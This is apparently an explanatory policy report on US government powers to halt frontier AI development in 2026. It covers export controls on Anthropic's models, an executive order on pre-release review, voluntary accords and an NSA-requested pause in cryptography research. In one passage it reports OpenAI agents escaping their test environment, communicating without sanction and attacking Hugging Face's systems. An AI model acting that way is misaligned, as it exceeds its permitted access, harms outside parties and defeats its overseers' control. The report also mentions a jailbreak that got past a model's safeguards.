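# Government powers to order or enforce a halt to frontier AI development

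## What would a government have to stop, and what kinds of legal power could do it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and each new model takes a very large amount of computing power. A government that judged a frontier model dangerous might want its developer to stop training it, cancel its release, or withdraw it from people who already use it. A halt order is any binding order to do so, from an official or a court. Most of the legal powers that could support a halt order predate the technology, and legislatures wrote them to control exports, deal with emergencies, recall unsafe goods or supervise licensed industries. Whether they fit AI depends a good deal on what the government is trying to stop.

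### From chips to a running model

Frontier AI development starts with installing tens of thousands of specialized chips in data centres. A government can restrict chip sales or refuse permits for data centres, but these measures act slowly. Developers keep the chips they already own, so a ban on new ones does not affect a model already in training.

The next stage a government could stop is the training run, the weeks or months of computing in which a developer makes a model from data. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers save intermediate versions, so they can usually interrupt a run and resume it later. An order to pause would therefore delay the developer and leave machines idle, whereas an order to delete the weights would destroy the model. Developers also keep adjusting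 a model after the main run, sometimes after its release, so officials drafting a halt order would have to define which of this work counts as training.

The company then uses the model itself, often well before any customer does. Staff test it, write software with it and use it to help design its successor. This can be the dangerous stage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an older model had made a company's research two to three times faster and a new one, still under development, made it roughly ten times faster. Tests showed that the new model had dangerous capabilities, but the company deployed it internally anyway because it feared that a less careful competitor would pull ahead. The company lost control of the process without ever having put the model on sale. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario for planning and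 gives it no probability. Part of it has since come closer to fact. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was writing that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about that summer.

Developers release models to the public in two ways. Most leading American developers keep the weights on machines they control and let customers use the model over the internet, so the developer can cut off access. Other developers publish the weights, and once people have downloaded them, an order to the developer cannot retrieve those copies.

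The last thing a government would have to stop is inference, which means continuing to run a finished model to produce outputs. It may take place in cloud companies' data centres and inside products that other businesses have built on the model. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems have handled the power to interrupt machines, Perez (2026) argues that this spread is a particular problem with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Many actors share control of them, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

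Suppose a company sells model A and is training a stronger model B in the same data centre. A regulator orders the company to end all outside access to A, and it complies. The order doesn't cover B, so training continues, and the company can now also use the chips that served A's customers to train B.

A real incident in July 2026 shows the same gap. OpenAI agents under internal test broke out of their closed environment, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Perez's account, about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned communication that preceded the attack, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that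 two models were involved: the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. An order against public access could have taken GPT-5.6 Sol away from its users, but it would not have affected the prototype, which had no public users. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype on its own initiative.

Legal power is also separate from shutdown capability, which is a developer's technical ability to stop a model or its training promptly. Officials may be entitled to order a stop that nobody can carry out, or may lack the authority to make a company use a working off-switch. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In about eighty percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic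 and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These figures cover AI systems in general, and very few of the incidents can have involved a frontier training run, so they are weak evidence about frontier developers. They do suggest that new legal powers would be of limited use against agents without the technical means to stop them.

### Six kinds of power

The powers that governments might use fall into six types. They differ in what officials must have in hand before they can act.

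| Power | What it does | What officials need first |
|---|---|---|
| Licence suspension | Takes away a company's permission to carry on an activity | A law that already forbids the activity without a licence, and a ground for suspension that the law recognizes |
| Emergency order | Commands or forbids conduct at once, usually for a limited time | A statute that grants emergency powers, and a finding that an emergency of the right kind exists |
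| Product withdrawal | Removes a product from sale or use | A product on the market or close to it, and evidence that it is unsafe or breaks the rules |
| Export licence requirement | Forbids a company to send technology abroad, or share it with foreign nationals, without permission | A statute that covers the technology, and a transfer to a foreign place or person |
| Court injunction | Compels a party to do something or to stop doing it, on a judge's order | A lawsuit by someone entitled to sue, and a legal wrong that the judge accepts as real or imminent |
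| Informal request | Asks a company to hold back | No statute, only a company that is willing to agree |

A licensing system could cover training from its first day, if the legislature wrote it that way. Product withdrawal powers usually can't stop training, since a half-trained model is not yet a product. Export controls can apply even if a model never leaves the country, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Frontier companies employ many foreign nationals, so export rules can interfere with work in the companies' own offices.

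### How a halt order fares in court

In the United States, an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, known as its statutory authority. An order to a private company without that authority is open to immediate legal challenge. The president also relies mostly on powers granted by Congress, apart from a limited set that come directly from the Constitution. An executive order can tell agencies how to use their existing authority, but it generally cannot create new authority over private firms. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, did not claim to create any. It recognized the risks of frontier models, as Perez points out, but it named nobody who may order a halt, and it expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval for the development of new models.

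A company that receives a halt order can ask a court to examine it, a process called judicial review. The judge decides whether a statute allows the order, whether the agency followed the required procedure and gave reasons that its evidence supports, and whether the order violates a constitutional right. The judge does not normally decide whether the model was dangerous enough to justify stopping it.

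Full review can take a year or more, and filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the order, so each side will want a temporary ruling. A preliminary injunction is a court order that suspends or compels conduct while the case is decided. A developer can seek one against the agency's order, and a government that has no power to issue orders itself can seek one against the developer. A US judge weighs whether the party requesting the injunction is likely to win the case, whether that party would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, how that harm compares with the burden on the other side, and the public interest. Judges apply a similar test to a stay, which suspends an order or ruling while a court reviews it.

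In a hypothetical case, an agency orders a developer to stop a training run, and the developer complies but sues. Two weeks later a judge grants a preliminary injunction, and training resumes. The government appeals and asks the higher court to stay the injunction. If the court agrees, the run stops again before any court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Since a run lasts only weeks or months, the temporary rulings may well settle the matter in practice.

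### Reach, speed and exposure to challenge

Powers as different as a telephone call and a licensing statute can be compared by their reach, speed, and exposure to legal challenge. Reach is which stages a power covers, especially whether it covers training or only release and use. Speed is the time between an official's decision and the machines stopping, including the time needed to create the power if it does not yet exist. Exposure to legal challenge is how likely a court is to block the order or strike it down.

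A power that does well on one test often does badly on another. An official can make an informal request in minutes, about any stage of development, and courts will usually have little to review, but the company can refuse. A licensing law that expressly covered training would provide much firmer legal authority, but a legislature might need years to pass it. Emergency and export powers fall between the two. Officials can use them quickly because the statutes are broad, but that breadth also makes lawsuits more likely.

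### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 many of the people who build frontier models began to ask for some means of slowing down. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a halt. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

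Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing a three-step plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers. The second step is harder for companies to take without government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

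Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and the head of Google DeepMind backed the call the same day, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their endorsement was fairly modest, however. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm the result, and that it "does not mean halting model training".

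Public officials mostly responded with requests of their own. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. The letter was a request because state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no power to interrupt a system. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the pact "morally binding", meaning that no court could enforce it. The text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

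In November, Amodei described possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design of their own successors. These limits would apply directly to development inside a company, but they are still only an outline, and the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that the companies would agree on the limits under this plan, and that safeguards would be required before each increase in capability.

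None of these statements, pacts and proposals gives any official the power to stop anyone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that no AI safety bill had enough support in Congress to advance in mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down if they wished, and ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its lead over China. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order model shutdowns. Trump saw no need for new restrictions, and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Three months earlier, his administration had used one such power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models for all users.

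## What did the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic show?

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations, for defending against cyberattacks. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. According to Perez, the classifiers passed requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

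The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States, from accessing either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

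### The dispute over the bypass

Officials acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

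Anthropic agreed that the bypass existed but considered it minor. The technique had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, removing access to Fable 5 denied attackers very little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

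Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But the government disclosed no specific finding to support the more serious account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers from that office tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

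### The return of the models

Commerce eased the order in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under export control, although it was the same model with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time".

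Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, and computing power for government testing. Commerce therefore used a control on two existing models to obtain commitments about models Anthropic had not yet built.

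### How the export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which items need a licence, for which destinations and for which users. The rules cover sending an item out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and passing it to a new user inside a foreign country. They also cover "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show such technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

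BIS normally changes the rules by publishing new ones. An is-informed letter is much faster, because BIS only has to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement takes effect at once. The letter does not ban the export outright, but the company must wait for a licence that Commerce may never grant. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and keeps them private. Kessler told the House committee that a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

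The letter to Anthropic was far broader than earlier letters. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found two legal grounds in the letter, neither of which easily applies.

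One ground for the order was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation is tied to named countries, and Commerce also used it to cut off Canadians and Germans.

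The other ground was the Act's section on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This section does allow Commerce to impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence, but only for technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass it. They also asked whether freely available models had the same capability.

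### Weights, outputs or any use

It was also unclear what Commerce had controlled. Rozenshtein argues that the model's weights are the easiest thing to bring under export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration later abandoned. But Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers when customers used the model, so a control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees with access to them and hardly any of the public.

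Commerce could instead have meant to control what the model produces. The regulations define technology broadly, as information required to develop, produce or use another item. If a foreign user persuaded Fable 5 to explain how to build controlled software for breaking into computers, the answer might well count as a controlled export, though a recipe or a translated poem would not. To justify cutting foreigners off from all of the model's output, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

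The broadest reading is that any use of the model by a foreigner, even over the internet, is an export. Mayer Brown reads the letter this way, and Anthropic complied as if this were correct. This reading explains the order best, but it has the least support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. Companies that sell online services have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

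Members of Congress had taken the same view of the law five months before the order. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would extend the 2018 Act to remote access by foreign persons where the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad because they can't buy them. In the House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said that the law did not explicitly cover it.

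A judge might give little weight to members' statements from 2026, because they are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. But the statements agree with the bureau's own published opinions, which makes the broad reading harder to defend. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the bill in the Senate, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged senators in February to pass it. The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in early August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

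BIS itself took a more conventional approach in November, when it regulated the rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Because the requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to treat remote use as an export. The rule covers only hardware, so it does not settle the question about models.

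### What a court could review

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would have made a lawsuit difficult because it removes most of the grounds on which companies usually challenge an agency. Such challenges normally rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment before most new rules and lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under that Act from both provisions. Anthropic would therefore have had no obvious legal basis for raising its best factual argument, that weaker models could do the same things.

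Anthropic could still bring constitutional claims, since US courts do not assume that Congress meant to bar them. It could claim, for example, that officials were punishing it for its views. Many people suspected this in June because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge found that measure unlawful in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

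A company can also argue that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Act, but this type of claim, called ultra vires, is hard to win. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a textile company from Xinjiang challenged its place on the department's export blacklist. Commerce had listed it over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the Act did not allow listings on human-rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction. To succeed, the company needed to show that Commerce had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not merely that it had adopted a debatable interpretation.

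By that standard, the argument that the identification process was skipped looks stronger than the argument about the meaning of "export", because the Act requires that process. Commerce could still have relied on the military-intelligence regulation and limited the order to the countries that regulation names. Even that narrower order might have taken Fable 5 away from everyone, because Anthropic could not identify a Russian citizen living in Ohio any more than it could identify foreigners in general.

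Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the complaint argued the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel.

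### Could the same tool stop training?

The June letter applied to two finished models, and only when they were transferred abroad or to a foreign person. It did not stop Anthropic from training any model. Throughout those eighteen days, American employees in an American data centre could lawfully have run Mythos 5, studied it and used it to help build its successor.

Commerce could write a letter aimed at a model still in training, requiring a licence before any foreign person received the weights, source code or technical methods. Its legal basis would be stronger than the June order's in one respect. People who work on a training run often handle the weights and code directly, so there would be no need to argue about remote use by customers. The developer would have to take employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents off the project that day. Training would continue if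 enough staff remained to run it, but how much it slowed would depend on how many of the removed employees were essential and how much of the work AI systems were already doing.

Rozenshtein warns that such a control might remove the researchers needed to fix the safety problem, and that in the long run it would make foreign talent hard to recruit. Commerce may have recognized this too, since Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people it exempted.

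The location of the computers also matters. A developer that trains a model in the Gulf has to send chips, software and perhaps weights across a border, and Commerce can hold up each of those transfers. A training run in Texas with an all-American staff involves no transfer that needs a license. The 2018 Act lets Commerce restrict some activities of Americans directly, but these involve support for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for foreign military and intelligence services. Training a general-purpose commercial model would be hard to describe as such support. An export control can therefore halt a release extremely quickly, but it can only obstruct training.

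### The power after the settlement

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no procedure. Other developers had made no such commitments, but Kessler's testimony in July was plainly meant for them too. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pre-release review of new models set up by Executive Order 14409. In late June, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Is-informed letters are private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Commerce has since sent one to another AI developer.

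On 3 August, five Democratic senators demanded an explanation in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They granted that officials may have had real security concerns, but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it would push customers towards Chinese models. They asked what standards officials would use to restrict a model's development, release, export or continued use, and what legal authority they would have for each restriction. They also asked whether a company would receive notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. The June procedure had not clearly offered any of these. The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer and said that a proper system needed a statute. Anthropic had taken a similar position on the night of the order, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments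 under a fair and transparent law.

A second letter might not cut off American users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can identify its foreign users can obey this kind of order by disconnecting only them.

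## How far can officials get by asking instead of ordering?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may choose those partners together with the government.

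The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The review might therefore miss a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its ability to help design a biological weapon.

The executive order gives officials no power to hold a model back once the 30 days are over. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the framework relies on incentives to take part and does not make release depend on government approval.

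The order's promise not to authorize mandatory licensing covers only the section it appears in, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic its export-control letter without contradicting the order. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the promise.

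The administration presented the review as a security measure that would not slow the industry. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The practical argument is that new models can find software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, so a few weeks of early access gives defenders a head start. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones.

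### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request before the framework existed. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter. Instead it released a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said publicly that it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

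The request delayed the general release by thirteen days. Neither the executive order nor any statute required OpenAI to wait for approval. In its notice, OpenAI mentioned only who outside the company could have access to the model, so there is no sign that the request limited training or internal use.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had a real choice. Its managers had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the company must have taken note, and that the Anthropic order serves as an implicit threat behind every later request. OpenAI did not say it felt threatened, so this is an inference about its motive, but Kessler's July warning to companies that ignored the voluntary review makes it reasonable.

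### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller AI developers were also unhappy, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

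In September, a coalition of groups called for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The framework was still private in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether participating developers may share models with foreign governments. The public therefore knows very little about the framework beyond what the order told the agencies to write.

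Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In Conner's view, the administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release, without a law from Congress. Secrecy makes this more dangerous, because a president could quietly hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. Within a week of the signing, Heath (2026) had objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

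The label is partly right. A developer that expects punishment for refusing has little practical freedom to release a model early. But a licensing law makes release without permission illegal in itself. Under this framework, officials would need some other power to act against a developer that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A licensing law would also normally give applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. The framework may leave companies with many of the burdens of licensing while giving the government less certain control.

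Conner's think tank accepts that an administration may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to authorize such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### The White House Accord

Trump made a more public request on 29 September with the White House Accord, which he signed alongside leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to outside audits, board oversight and "robust internal controls". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

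None of these steps requires a company to stop anything, even if an auditor finds that its controls have failed. The Accord mainly gives officials a promise to invoke when they want something. They invoked it within ten weeks, in a dispute over research that the public did not know about in September.

### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to threaten some of this protection. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government in private talks that summer that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in use, but believed they plausibly could with enough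 computing power.

The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times story that made the request public on 3 December. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

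Reuters gave the fullest account, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused cryptography work at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The date of OpenAI's pause is less clear, but The Information reported on 30 November that the company had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs.

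All of this comes from unnamed sources. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Several news organizations agree on the main point, but they may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

The companies have confirmed part of the story. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent their use in developing new attacks. The statement mentions neither a pause nor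 a request for one. It does cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, which may mean that someone had proposed slowing it.

Altman came closer to confirming that the government had intervened. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had been right to reserve for itself the decision about how such work was conducted, who saw the results and when. He did not say that OpenAI had stopped any work.

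If the unnamed sources are right, this is the closest the US government has come to halting frontier AI research itself, which the June export order did not affect. But the halt covered only one subject, and none of the reports describes a company that stopped training a model. Its scope is also unclear. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November, while Anthropic was supposedly observing the pause, the company announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Either those results predated the pause or the pause allowed some cryptographic work.

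Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release. A pause that covered those tests would also leave a developer knowing less about its own model, unless the NSA did the testing instead.

The NSA wants to go further, according to the Reuters sources. It has shown the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' efforts to find weaknesses in encryption, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. A clearance rule would force companies to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep key research for American staff, much as the June order had threatened to do. One source said some foreign cryptographers might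 lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

The same sources said that researchers at the companies and outside cryptographers are frustrated. One noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. These objections apply to any halt in one country, but they are especially strong for mathematics because a rival can rediscover a result without stealing anything.

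On 5 December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord covers audits and board committees, but Clayton treated it as a general promise to cooperate. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He names neither the models nor his sources, so readers cannot tell whether officials ordered or requested those changes.

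### When a request becomes coercion

US officials may argue hard to persuade a company to do something, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats of government power to suppress speech, even without a formal order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but in its notices it thanked distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what a distributor had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them and returned its unsold copies. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship in practice and struck the system down.

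The court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court ruled that this would be unlawful coercion if true. To identify coercion, judges look at how the official worded the request, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

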